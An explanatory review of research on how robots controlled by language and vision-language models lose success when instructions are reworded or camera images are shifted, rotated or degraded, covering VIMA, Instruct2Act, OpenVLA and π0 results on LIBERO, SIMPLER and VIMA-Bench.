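# How small changes in instructions or camera input make robots run by language and vision-language models fail

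## How robots are controlled by language and vision-language models

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Vision-language models (VLMs) also take images as input. Since about 2022, robotics researchers have built both into the software that moves robot arms, so that people can give instructions in ordinary words instead of programming. The best of these robots now complete nearly all the tasks in some standard simulator tests. But the same robots may pick up the wrong object or close their grippers on nothing after someone swaps a word for a synonym, mistypes a letter or bumps the camera. In *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) noted that this is odd, because a chatbot will usually name the same capital of France however the question is phrased.

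A robot's policy is the program that maps camera images and an instruction to the robot's next movement. There are two main ways to build one, and a single request can show the difference. *GIFT* (2026) lists four tasks for a small arm, the WidowX, from SIMPLER, a simulator test described below. One of them is "Put carrot on plate". This is the task's canonical instruction, the exact wording the benchmark supplies. A person would more likely say "put the carrot on the plate".

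### A language model that writes a program

*Instruct2Act* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) has an LLM write a short Python program for each instruction. For a plain-language request, the LLM receives only text: a list of functions it may call, some worked examples, and the instruction. Every step that depends on what is on the table in front of the robot happens later, when the program runs.

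To put the carrot on the plate, such a program would first get one picture from a camera above the table. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) outlines every object in the picture without naming any, and the program cuts the objects out. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, then compares each cut-out with the phrase "the carrot". The program treats the best match as the carrot and repeats the comparison for "the plate". A fixed formula converts the two positions in the picture into positions on the table, and a ready-made skill, PickPlace, moves whatever lies at the first position to the second.

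The person's words matter twice here. They guide the LLM's choice of functions, and the noun phrases travel on to CLIP as search terms.

Some of the LLM's mistakes, such as a missing bracket, stop the Python program with an error, and the LLM can then rewrite it. But a program that runs and searches for the wrong thing raises no error. Huang and colleagues also printed several programs that the LLM wrote for one instruction, to put a polka-dot block into a green container. When the LLM had function definitions but no worked examples, one of its three attempts took the container's position from the list of workspace limits instead of from the picture. When it had both definitions and examples, it wrote a program that followed the intended steps.

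This design needs no robot training, and anyone who reads Python can check the plan. On six simulated tasks it averaged 84.4% success, matching a policy trained specifically for that benchmark. Much of this success depends on hand-made filters that remove shadows and stray outlines from the images. In a separate comparison, success was 84.1% with the filters and 51.0% without them. The robot can only use the skills on its list, and running several large models for each request is slow.

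Huang and colleagues also tried misspelling words and replacing "Rotate" with "Spin", and they reported that the LLM handled these changes. They gave no success rates, so these trials are only a demonstration. Wu and colleagues later measured average losses of 22.2% and 14.6% in two systems, including Instruct2Act.

### One network from image and words to movement

The other system in that study was VIMA, by Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022). It is an early form of the second design, in which a single trained network takes in the image and the instruction and outputs the action. A language encoder turns the instruction into vectors. An object detector finds the objects on the table and represents each by its position and a small crop of the image. A transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, combines these inputs and predicts where the gripper should pick up an object and where it should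 place it.

VIMA still relies on fixed parts. Its detector is a separate model, and a built-in skill performs the pick-and-place motion, so in the carrot task VIMA only has to make one decision about two positions. Unlike Instruct2Act, VIMA learns to choose positions from demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues generated 650,000 of them with scripted programs that had access to the exact location of every object.

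Learning from demonstrations in this way is imitation learning. Wu and colleagues state the objective in a form that covers nearly all the policies in this field. With $o$ for the observation, it reads:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log P\left(a_t^{k}\mid o_t^{k},\,h_t^{k},\,i^{k};\,\theta\right)$$

Here $k$ indexes the demonstrations and $t$ indexes the moments within each one. At each moment, the demonstrator took an action $a$ given the observation $o$ (mainly the camera image), the history $h$ of earlier moments, and the instruction $i$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible given $o$, $h$, and $i$. Many later models use the current image without the history.

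The formula scores the network on how well it matches the demonstrator at each moment, not on whether the carrot ends up on the plate. Each demonstration also comes with its own instruction $i$ in one particular wording. If the data contain only one wording per task, the objective doesn't directly train the network to treat another wording the same way.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM, already trained on images and text, that is trained further with this objective or a similar one. OpenVLA, a typical example, is a policy with 7 billion parameters, built by training an existing VLM on about a million robot episodes. At each step it takes the camera image and the instruction and produces seven numbers, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. It chooses each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model chooses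 its next word. For the carrot task, it outputs one small movement after another until the gripper has closed on the carrot and carried it over. The network never has to identify explicitly which object is the carrot or where it is, and there is no program an engineer could read to find out why it went for the wrong object.

A VLA seldom works well on a new robot until researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of demonstrations from the new setting. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, used 500 demonstrations for each group of ten tasks. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, also changed how the model produces actions. OpenVLA took a third of a second per step, too slow for smooth control. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight steps in a single pass, as continuous values instead of choices from a list, and is trained to minimise the average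 gap between predicted and demonstrated actions. Average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times as fast. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers experiments on a UR5 arm, describes the change as a move from a language-inspired formulation to a control-oriented one.

Other VLAs differ mostly in this last stage. Some use diffusion, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise over several rounds until a plausible movement remains. In a related method, flow matching, the network learns to push the random numbers towards a good action. Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5 use flow matching, as does NVIDIA's GR00T. The table lists seven models that *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested under one protocol, with their success on unaltered LIBERO tasks.

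| Model | Design | How it produces actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLM joined to a specialised action network | Flow matching | 97.0% |
| TBD-VLA | Action tokens generated in blocks | Diffusion inside each block, one block after another | 95.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | General policy with parts that adapt to the robot's body | Flow matching | 95.0% |
| AVA-VLA | Uses the task's history to direct visual attention | Continuous prediction | 95.0% |
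| CogACT | VLM paired with a separate action module | Diffusion | 94.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA with faster, continuous control | Several steps in one pass | 92.5% |
| UniVLA | Shared code for movements across different robots | Translates the code into commands | 79.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT scores lower in Chen and colleagues' tests than in those of its developers, Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues reported results from the best of several saved versions of each model, while Chen and colleagues limited every model to 220 steps, which may have cut some long tasks short. Scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

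### Planning once, or reading the camera again

An action chunk is a series of steps that a policy predicts together. OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight steps of its chunk before it takes in a new image. Chen and colleagues set the chunk length to ten steps for all seven models, so a model predicts at most about 22 chunks per rollout (one attempt at one task from one starting position).

Instruct2Act's carrot program takes one picture, works out two positions and moves the arm. If the plate slides while the arm is moving, the carrot lands where the plate used to be. VIMA gets a new image after each complete pick-and-place motion, and the original OpenVLA gets one after every small step. A policy that takes new images during the movement has a chance to recover if the grasp slips or the carrot rolls.

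The model is much less likely to correct an error that recurs in every image. If someone has turned the camera slightly, each new image is off by the same amount. The instruction also stays the same throughout a rollout, so awkward wording is part of the input for every prediction.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from three simulated benchmarks. Each task in them has a goal and a canonical instruction. A layout is one starting arrangement of the objects, such as a carrot and a plate in specific positions. The success check is code that inspects the simulated objects and returns yes or no. It doesn't use the instruction the robot received, so researchers can change the wording and keep the test the same.

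Jiang and colleagues released VIMA-Bench together with VIMA. It has 17 task templates on a simulated tabletop, from putting one object into another to following a motion shown in video frames, and its prompts can mix words with pictures. The simplest template counts as solved if the chosen object lies within the bounds of the container. The benchmark has four levels of tests, each further from the training data. At the first level, only the placement of the objects is new. The second level has new combinations of familiar objects and textures, the third has unfamiliar objects and textures, and the fourth has new tasks.

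LIBERO is the benchmark that appears most often in work on VLAs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study how a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They define a task as a set of possible starting states plus a goal written as logical conditions. For the task of putting the carrot on the plate, the condition would be On(carrot, plate). LIBERO has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each.

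Three of its suites have ten tasks apiece and vary one thing at a time:

- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
- LIBERO-Object asks for a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes what the robot should do with them.

The remaining 100 tasks mix these demands. Ninety short ones form LIBERO-90, and ten longer ones form LIBERO-Long (some papers write LIBERO-10).

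The difference between the suites matters for language because in LIBERO-Goal the opening image gives no clue to the task. A policy therefore has to use the instruction, though it may need very little from it. Liu and colleagues found that, for the networks they tested, full task descriptions worked no better than task ID numbers. Those networks were much smaller than today's VLAs, but the finding shows that a policy can do well on LIBERO while using the instruction as little more than a label.

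Six of the seven models in the table score above 90% on standard LIBERO, but all of them lost much of that success when Chen and colleagues disturbed the input. Standard LIBERO no longer distinguishes very well between good policies.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, to test policies trained on real-robot data without running real robots. It simulates two common set-ups, Google's robot and the WidowX arm from the Bridge dataset. They tuned the simulated arm until it traced the same paths as the real one, and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. They wanted a simulator that ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests, even if it isn't a perfect replica. In about 1,500 evaluation episodes, the simulated and real results correlated strongly, and the simulator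 also reproduced the policies' sensitivity to changed conditions. The policies tested, such as RT-1-X and Octo, are older than π0.5 or GR00T, so for newer models the match is a reasonable assumption that still needs checking.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, used both SIMPLER and LIBERO. They started with SIMPLER's four WidowX tasks and built 16 more from the benchmark's own parts. Their π0 had been fine-tuned on Bridge data that already included rephrased instructions, and their π0.5 on every LIBERO suite except the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90. The two benchmarks also count success differently. A LIBERO rollout passes if the goal holds at any step, while a rollout on SIMPLER's Bridge tasks is judged at the 60th frame. A robot that put the carrot on the plate and then knocked it off could therefore pass under LIBERO's rule but fail under SIMPLER's.

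### Changes that leave the task alone

A goal-preserving perturbation changes the input but not the task or the test for success. In language, it can be a rewording, such as "place the carrot on the plate" instead of "put carrot on plate" or, in an example from Wu and colleagues, "Grab the red ball off the table" instead of "Pick up the red ball from the table". In camera input, it can be a small shift of the whole scene to the left in the picture after someone knocks the tripod. The carrot and the plate haven't moved, and success still depends on whether the carrot is on the plate.

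The boundary of the definition is unclear because Chen and colleagues include instructions that leave out necessary detail. The check then holds the robot to a goal that the words no longer fully state, and a person might fail that test too. Watts and Cui were stricter when they compared single words. They discarded a comparison if the word that did worse could have described more than one object in the scene, since real ambiguity might have caused the failure. Failure after a vague request is weaker evidence of a fault in the robot than failure after a clear request in unfamiliar words.

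Inputs that someone optimises to fool a model are a separate subject, because ordinary users don't produce them. Jailbreaks are also a separate subject, because people use them to make a robot do something forbidden, whereas the user here only wants the robot to do an ordinary task, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

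## How a small input change becomes a failed task

Wu and colleagues ran one of the earliest controlled tests of how small input changes affect robots run by language models. They took two systems that could do tabletop tasks, altered the instruction's wording or the camera image, and counted how often the robots still succeeded. Their proposed explanation, which is partly mathematical, accounts for only some of what they measured, and some of the measurements have problems.

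The main figures differ between versions of this work. Wu, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, tested VIMA, Instruct2Act and KnowNo, a planner that asks a person for help when it is unsure. They reported average losses of 21.2% from changed prompts and 30.2% from changed images. Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, kept only VIMA and reported 19.4% and 29.1%. The losses of 22.2% and 14.6% given earlier for VIMA and Instruct2Act are in percentage points and come from the March 2025 revision, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*.

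VIMA's success rates under reworded instructions are the same in the VIMA-only version and the 2025 revision, except for one that changed from 60.0% to 62.7%, so the revision evidently reuses those runs. Readers can therefore use the VIMA-only version to see sample rewordings and a separate result for each change to the image.

### Searching for the most harmful instruction

Training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, and Wu and colleagues turn this around. They hold the trained parameters $\theta^{*}$ fixed and search for a new instruction:

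$$i_{\text{perturb}}=\arg\min_{i'\in\Omega_i}\sum_{t}\log P\left(a_t\mid o_t,h_t,i';\theta^{*}\right),\qquad \Omega_i=\{i' : d(i',i)\le\epsilon\}$$

The set $\Omega_i$ contains every instruction $i'$ whose distance $d$ from the original instruction $i$ is at most $\epsilon$. The formula's solution is the instruction in this set that makes the correct actions least probable. One could write the same problem for images, with a limit on how much the image may change.

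The formula does not define the distance $d$. For instructions, $d$ has to measure meaning, because changing one word in "put the carrot on the plate" to get "put the carrot on the stove" changes the task, while an elaborate paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still ask for the same thing. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo, a general-purpose language model, whether a rewording still carried the same information. For images, they used SSIM, a standard score that compares the structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

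The formula also lowers the probability of only one sequence of correct actions, so a robot can depart from that sequence without failing the task, for example by grasping the carrot by the other end.

Wu and colleagues didn't solve this search problem. They treated each robot as a black box and didn't use its internal probabilities. According to the notes published with their code, an older language model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, wrote the rewordings. The closest they came to a search was a rule in the VIMA-only version, which picked the available change that disrupted the robot most while staying similar to the original. On a simple task of putting an object into a container, VIMA succeeded in 66.0% to 76.7% of trials under each type of rewording alone, and in 50.0% when the rule chose the rewording. When the rule chose among image changes, success fell to 4.7%. The main results therefore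 show the effect of typical members of $\Omega_i$, which is smaller than the effect of the worst members.

### Four places where the parts can disagree

Wu and colleagues trace the failures to the way engineers assemble these robots. High-quality robot data are scarce and training is expensive, so most systems combine an image encoder, a language model and a control program, each built by different people from different data. Wu and colleagues describe four mismatches between pairs of these parts, which they call misalignments.

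Text-image misalignment occurs when the system fails to connect a phrase with the object it describes. For example, a system with poorly matched text and image encoders may treat "red swirl block" and "vibrant, crimson block adorned with mesmerizing swirling patterns" as two different objects, although a person would see that both phrases describe the same one. Text-action misalignment occurs when the system fails to connect the verb and sentence structure with the right movement. Many systems have learned a rigid template such as "Put A to B" and may not make the same movement when told "Place A inside B".

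In perception-world misalignment, the robot's picture of the scene doesn't match the actual scene. Wu and colleagues describe a robot that relies on a red block being at coordinates $(x,y)$. If someone moves the block to $(x',y')$, the robot may reach for the old position, whereas a person would look for the block. Finally, a sound plan can fail when the robot carries it out, which they call LLM-action misalignment. A language model writing robot code may use a wrong variable name or misinterpret what an available function does.

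A few recorded failures from the VIMA-only version fit these descriptions. In one, the instruction was to put a striped letter R into a polka-dot pan. After a mild rewording that kept the colours, patterns and both nouns, VIMA picked up the wrong object and put it in the wrong place. In another, Wu and colleagues shifted the image slightly, and VIMA picked up the right object but missed the container. They selected these cases as illustrations. The main experiments record only success or failure, so their results don't show which pair of parts disagreed in a given trial.

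LLM-action misalignment has the least evidence, because changing the input can't perturb the plan directly. Wu and colleagues instead compared Instruct2Act, which writes code, with VIMA, which outputs positions. But the two systems also differ in their language models, vision and training, and any of these could explain a difference in success.

### Does one wrong step ruin the rest?

A chatbot that words one sentence badly can still give the right answer. Wu and colleagues argue that a robot has less room for error, since every action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. They assume that, on inputs like the training data, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability at most $\delta$ at each step. For a task of $T$ steps they then write:

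$$\Delta\le\delta T+(1-\delta)\bigl(\delta(T-1)+(1-\delta)\cdots\bigr)\approx O(\delta T^{2})$$

$\Delta$ can't be the probability of making a mistake over the whole trajectory, although the paper describes it that way. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, $\delta T^{2}$ equals 100, and a probability never exceeds 1.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain that the expression counts the steps a robot is expected to waste if it never recovers from its first error. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\delta(1-\delta)^{t-1}$, and the robot then wastes that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible $t$ gives the expected number of wasted steps. This number grows with $\delta T^{2}$ while errors are rare and levels off at $T$, since a robot can't waste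 more steps than the task has.

The probability that Wu and colleagues wanted to find has a simpler form if errors at different steps are independent. The chance of completing $T$ steps without an error is then $(1-\delta)^{T}$, where $\delta$ is the chance of an error at each step.

| | Error rate 0.1% per step | Error rate 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flawless run | 90.5% | 36.6% |
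| Expected wasted steps if the robot never recovers | 4.9 | 37.2 |
| $\delta T^{2}$ | 10 | 100 |

Even with the correction, a rise in the error rate that would be hard to notice in any single step increases the share of runs with a mistake from one in ten to nearly two in three. But the calculation doesn't show that a synonym causes such a rise. Wu and colleagues state that $\delta$ will be much higher on unfamiliar inputs, and only an experiment can establish by how much.

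Most tasks also don't require a flawless run. A gripper that drifts a centimetre to the left can move back at the next step. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews results for tasks in which recovery is possible, meaning that a single mistake adds at most a fixed amount $\mu$ to the loss if the robot acts correctly afterwards. It considers DAgger, a method in which the policy practises on its own and an expert labels the correct action in the situations it reaches. With DAgger, the loss on these tasks grows with $\mu T$ instead of $T^{2}$. If a mistake loses at most five steps, a robot with a 1% error rate over 100 steps loses about five steps on average, compared with 37 for a robot that never recovers.

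A robot can recover from an error only if both the task and the policy allow it. It can pick up a carrot that it dropped beside the plate, but not one that rolled off the table. And if the policy was trained only on clean demonstrations, its training data may not include a carrot beside the plate. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case even access to an expert doesn't remove the $T^{2}$ growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that in practice, many experiments have found that errors accumulate in policies that learn from fixed demonstrations, and that DAgger-like training helps. It adds that part of the benefit may be unrelated to the task's length. It also lists a less demanding option, adding noise while collecting demonstrations so that the data include corrections.

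The assumption of independent errors fits changed inputs poorly. If the policy matches "receptacle" to the wrong container, it will probably do so at every step. That run is likely to go wrong from the start, while a run in which the policy matches the word to the right container may have no problem.

VIMA makes it possible to separate the two explanations because it completes the simplest tasks with one pick-and-place decision ($T=1$), so errors cannot accumulate across decisions.

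### Two systems, four tasks and seven changes

Wu and colleagues chose four tasks from VIMA-Bench:

- Visual Manipulation asks the robot to put a particular object into a particular container.
- Scene Understanding asks for every object with the texture shown in a reference picture to go into a container of a given colour.
- Sweep without Exceeding asks the robot to sweep a set number of objects into a three-sided area without crossing a line.
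- Pick in order then Restore has the robot move one object through several containers in a given order and finally return it to where it started.

Wu and colleagues changed the input in seven ways. Four reworded the instruction by replacing the names of objects, replacing descriptive words such as colours and patterns, paraphrasing the sentence, or adding extra detail. The other three altered the image by inserting an object, moving or distorting the whole picture, or reducing its quality. The researchers report 150 trials for each combination.

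In the main experiment, only the positions of the objects were new. By Jiang and colleagues' definition of this test level, every prompt also appears word for word in VIMA's training data. VIMA's score without perturbations therefore measures its performance on wording it was trained on.

The table shows success rates averaged over the seven changes. "Kept" is retention, the success rate after the changes divided by the rate before them.

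| Task | VIMA before | VIMA after | VIMA kept | Instruct2Act before | Instruct2Act after | Instruct2Act kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Manipulation | 98.7% | 69.9% | 71% | 47.4% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Scene Understanding | 100.0% | 85.4% | 85% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 38% |
| Sweep without Exceeding | 94.7% | 85.0% | 90% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 60% |
| Pick in order then Restore | 48.0% | 14.5% | 30% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 12% |

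On Visual Manipulation, replacing the object names lowered VIMA's success rate from 98.7% to 66.7%. VIMA does this task in one decision, so the error rate of that decision rose from 1.3% to 33.3%. The error occurred between reading the sentence and choosing the two positions. Because errors could not accumulate over time, the growth formula doesn't explain this result, though it may matter more for a VLA that takes a hundred small steps.

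Scene Understanding is just as short, and the same kind of rewording left VIMA at 90.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that VIMA's training included many vision-dependent tasks like this. In the VIMA-only version, they also point out that Visual Manipulation refers to several objects by description, so the robot must match more phrases to objects on the table.

VIMA was more sensitive to wording when the objects were less familiar. In Visual Manipulation, ornate descriptions of colours and patterns lowered its success rate by 32 percentage points with familiar objects, 34 with new combinations of them and 51 with objects it had never seen. With standard wording, it still solved 95.0% of the tasks involving unfamiliar objects. It also succeeded most of the time when only the description was unfamiliar, but it failed about half the trials when both the description and the object were.

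### Why tasks with a fixed order suffer most

VIMA kept 30% of its success on "Pick in order then Restore" and at least 70% on every other task, probably because mistakes accumulate when a task needs several correct moves. With two intermediate containers, the robot has to make three correct moves, and the whole attempt fails if one container is out of order. A mistake matters less in sweeping, since the order of the objects is irrelevant and the robot can often make up for a missed stroke with another.

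Errors accumulating over three moves can account for most of VIMA's drop in success on the ordered task, but not all of it. Replacing object names left VIMA with 68% of its success on Visual Manipulation, where it makes one move. If each of the three moves in the ordered task suffered equally and independently, VIMA would keep 31% of its success there, and its success rate would fall from 48.0% to about 15%. It fell to 8.7%. For simple paraphrases, the same calculation predicts 23%, and VIMA reached 16.0%. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of accumulation, because the robot reads the same odd phrase before each move. Its errors should therefore tend to occur in the same runs, which would leave more runs intact than the calculation assumes.

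Wu and colleagues give a second reason in the VIMA-only version. The language model that reworded these longer instructions tended to leave out steps. If the reworded instruction omits the second container, it no longer preserves the goal, and the robot can't be expected to visit that container. Some of the worst results in the study may therefore come from incomplete instructions.

That explanation must also be incomplete, because image noise did similar damage without changing the instruction. With noise, VIMA still scored 98.0% on Visual Manipulation, but its score on the ordered task fell from 48.0% to 17.3%. Chaining three moves that each succeed 98.0% of the time would hardly lower the score. Wu and colleagues believe VIMA has trouble generating structured sequences of actions. The robot also has to remember where the object was at the start, and its unperturbed score of 48.0% suggests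 it was already close to its limit.

Instruct2Act adds little here. It solved 3.4% of the ordered tasks with unchanged input and none after any of the four rewordings.

### Points lost and success kept

VIMA lost more points on average than Instruct2Act (22.2 versus 14.6), but Instruct2Act lost a larger share of its success. Over the four tasks, VIMA started at about 85% and lost roughly a quarter of that, while Instruct2Act started at about 28% and lost roughly half. The loss in points is the number of extra failures an owner would see per hundred attempts. The proportional loss better indicates how much of a system's ability depends on the input staying the same, though it becomes erratic when the starting success rate is low.

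Wu and colleagues also tested two of the tasks, Visual Manipulation and Pick in order then Restore, with new combinations of objects and with unfamiliar objects. VIMA lost 42% of its success and Instruct2Act lost 26%, so Instruct2Act did better on both measures. On the same two tasks at the easiest level, the losses work out to 43% for VIMA and 51% for Instruct2Act. VIMA's proportional loss barely changed as the material became less familiar, while Instruct2Act's halved. Wu and colleagues credit the planning ability of GPT-4-Turbo, the language model that wrote Instruct2Act's code in their tests.

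There are reasons to be careful with the Instruct2Act results:

- Its success with unchanged input rises as the benchmark gets harder, from 3.4% to 31.0% to 54.2% on the ordered task. Instruct2Act had no training on VIMA-Bench, so unfamiliar objects needn't trouble it, but it is hard to see why they should help so much.
- Poorer image quality cost it 35 points on Visual Manipulation at the easiest level and about 5 points on the same task with new combinations of familiar objects and textures.
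- Huang and colleagues, who built Instruct2Act, reported that it did better than VIMA on the ordered task. They used a different language model, text-davinci-003, but a newer one would be expected to do better, not to fall to 3.4%.
- Success rates of 3.4%, 6.9% and 10.3% can't come from 150 trials, where each success adds two-thirds of a point. They are exactly what one, two and three successes in 29 trials would give.

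If the number of trials was about 29, one success changes a success rate by more than three points, and many differences between Instruct2Act's scores are too small to interpret. VIMA's figures are more reliable because, with 150 trials, a rate near 67% is uncertain by seven or eight points either way, much less than the 32-point fall in Visual Manipulation.

In the text of the 2025 revision, Wu and colleagues say that changes to perception lowered Instruct2Act's performance by 21.5 points, but their results table gives an average drop of about 16.6. The table is probably right, because each headline figure is the mean of three category averages, and the headline figure of 14.6 follows only from the lower number.

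### How small were the changes in wording?

Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with rewordings a user might make without thinking, such as "grab" for "pick up". The rewordings in their experiment often go much further. To replace descriptive words, they prompted the language model to add redundant information or use "long, extended synonyms". In one example, "Put the red swirl block into the purple container" became an instruction about a block with a fiery hue "reminiscent of a crimson sunset" and a container the colour of an amethyst. The 2025 revision describes this type of change as substituting synonyms.

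That sentence also gives the container a swirling design, which the original doesn't mention. If the table held a plain purple container and a swirled one, even a careful person could choose the wrong one.

The categories also overlap. The sample of a simple paraphrase, "Place the crimson swirling block inside the violet receptacle", changes the verb, both colours and a noun, yet the 2025 revision counts it as a test of how well the system understands actions. The sample for replacing nouns also changes the colours, although the language model was prompted to leave them unchanged. VIMA's average loss was 18.7 points for the text-image category and 17.8 for the text-action category. Because the two categories have so much in common, these similar losses are weak evidence of which kind of misunderstanding is more frequent.

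The similarity scores should show whether the rewordings kept their meaning, but they changed between versions. For ornate descriptions in Visual Manipulation, the score is 0.133 in the VIMA-only version and 0.987 in the 2025 revision, although VIMA's success rate is 66.7% in both. For simple paraphrases of the ordered task, the score rose from 0.060 to 1.000, again with the same success rate. If the score is the share of 150 rewordings that GPT-4-Turbo accepted as equivalent, the number accepted for the ornate descriptions rose from 20 to 148. By the higher scores, nearly all of these instructions were inside the set $\Omega_i$, but by the lower scores most were outside it, and the failures are little evidence of sensitivity to small changes.

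A small trial in the VIMA-only version offers some independent evidence. Wu and colleagues gave a GPT-based program 30 examples of original and reworded instructions, had it guess the original from each new rewording, and then gave VIMA the guess. VIMA's success on Visual Manipulation returned to between 86% and 92%, depending on the type of rewording, compared with 98% for the original instructions. The rewordings must have kept most of the information, or the program couldn't have recovered the originals so often. This supports the higher scores, at least for the simplest task, but not conclusively, since the program had seen examples and the benchmark's small vocabulary makes guessing easier. The trial also suggests that VIMA struggled mostly with unfamiliar expressions, because the same requests worked again in the standard wording.

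Jiang and colleagues had found VIMA much less sensitive. When they masked or swapped random words in the prompt, sometimes changing its meaning, success fell only slightly. They credited T5, the pretrained language model that encodes VIMA's prompts. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a prompt with two words swapped still uses words that appeared in VIMA's training data, and "receptacle" may not have appeared there.

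The simple paraphrases are the closest to how people talk. They lowered VIMA's score by 22 points on Visual Manipulation, 6 on sweeping and 32 on the ordered task, but did not lower it on Scene Understanding. These figures are a better guide to the effect of ordinary rewording than the overall average.

### Is a rotated image a small change?

In the 2025 revision, VIMA scores 33.0% on Visual Manipulation under the category "Transform". That is the average over four changes with very different effects, which the VIMA-only version lists separately. The SSIM values in the table are for Visual Manipulation.

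| Change to the image | Size | SSIM | Visual Manipulation | Scene Understanding | Sweep without Exceeding | Pick in order then Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 48.0% |
| Blur | 11 × 11 filter | 0.926 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 39.3% |
| Noise | Standard deviation 25 | 0.055 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 92.7% | 17.3% |
| Shift | 5% of image size | 0.717 | 90.0% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 20.0% |
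| Rotation | Up to 2 degrees | 0.882 | 13.3% | 5.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| Crop and enlarge | 2% of image size | 0.891 | 16.7% | 6.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Warp | Corners moved within a 2% border | 0.885 | 12.0% | 6.7% | 48.7% | 0.0% |

SSIM, which measures how similar the altered image is to the original, doesn't predict how much a change will hurt performance. Noise leaves very little similarity by this measure but lowers VIMA's performance on Visual Manipulation by less than a point, while rotation preserves most of the image's structure and lowers performance by 85 points.

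VIMA tolerated blur partly because it didn't have to find the objects itself in this experiment. The simulator supplied a second image that labelled each pixel with the number of the object it belonged to. Blur and coloured noise in the camera picture don't change this second image. Instruct2Act has to find objects in the picture with SAM and CLIP, and poorer image quality lowered its score on Visual Manipulation from 47.4% to 12.1%. VIMA's tolerance of blur may not carry over to a robot that sees only through a camera.

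Rotating the image, unlike blurring it, changes where objects appear to be. A two-degree rotation is barely visible to a person, and a light knock to a camera could cause it. For a robot, the distance objects appear to move on the table is more relevant. The workspace is half a metre by one metre. If the image covers exactly this area, a two-degree rotation about the centre moves objects by at most 2 cm, and only those in the corners move that far. A 5% shift moves every object by up to 5 cm along the long side of the table. If only distance mattered, the shift would be more harmful, but VIMA succeeded in 90.0% of trials with the shift and 13.3% with the rotation.

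The nearly equal results for rotation, cropping and warping suggest a common cause. All three make the software calculate new pixels from neighbouring ones, whereas a shift can move existing pixels unchanged. In a normal photograph this only softens the edges. In an image of object numbers it could be serious, because a pixel halfway between object 3 and object 7 might become object 5. VIMA is sensitive to wrong object numbers. When Wu and colleagues added one rectangle with a wrong number to the image of object numbers, success on Visual Manipulation fell from 98.7% to 68.0%, compared with 96.7% when they put a white rectangle in the camera picture. Repeating the test with a method that never mixes object numbers would show whether this conjecture is right. If it is, much of the damage came from how the images were processed, not from the angle.

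Rotating the camera image, even cleanly, tests something different from replacing a word with a synonym. A robot told to pick up the "crimson" block still has the information it needs to find the red one. After a rotation, the block appears somewhere else in the image, but it hasn't moved on the table, and the robot must still reach its real position to pass the success check. A person pointing to the block using only that image would miss by the same centimetre or two, unless they noticed the rotation from the tilted edge of the table. Instruct2Act can't make that correction because it converts image positions into table positions with a fixed formula. The test is realistic, since cameras do get knocked, but it measures tolerance of a badly calibrated camera more than understanding of the scene.

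Wu and colleagues conclude that these robots handle changes in language better than changes in perception. Their averages for VIMA support this, with losses of about 18 points for each of the two language-related categories and 30 for perception. But the result depends on which image changes are averaged. Over the four tasks, VIMA lost 11 points with the 5% shift and 6 with lower image quality, but 15 with a simple paraphrase.

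## Sensitivity to the wording of instructions

The simple paraphrases that lowered VIMA's performance by about 15 points changed several words at once, so they can't show which word caused the drop. Watts and Cui changed one thing at a time in instructions for two newer policies, π0 and π0.5. π0.5 succeeded in every rollout when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of rollouts when told to "switch on the hot plate".

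Watts and Cui use the term "single-edit swing" for a case where two instructions for the same task differ by one edit, but their success rates differ by more than chance would readily explain. The table gives examples from π0 on SIMPLER and π0.5 on LIBERO.

| Model | Edit | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "stove" to "hot plate" | 100% to 2% |
| π0.5 | "plate" to "dish" | −56 points |
| π0.5 | "bowl" to "black bowl" | −20 points |
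| π0 | "plate" to "dish" | −19 points |
| π0 | "plate" to "yellow plate" | −22 points |
| π0 | "keyboard" to "black keyboard" | +42 points |
| π0 | "soda" to "pepsi" | +39 points |
| π0 | "Pepsi" to "pepsi" | +44 points |
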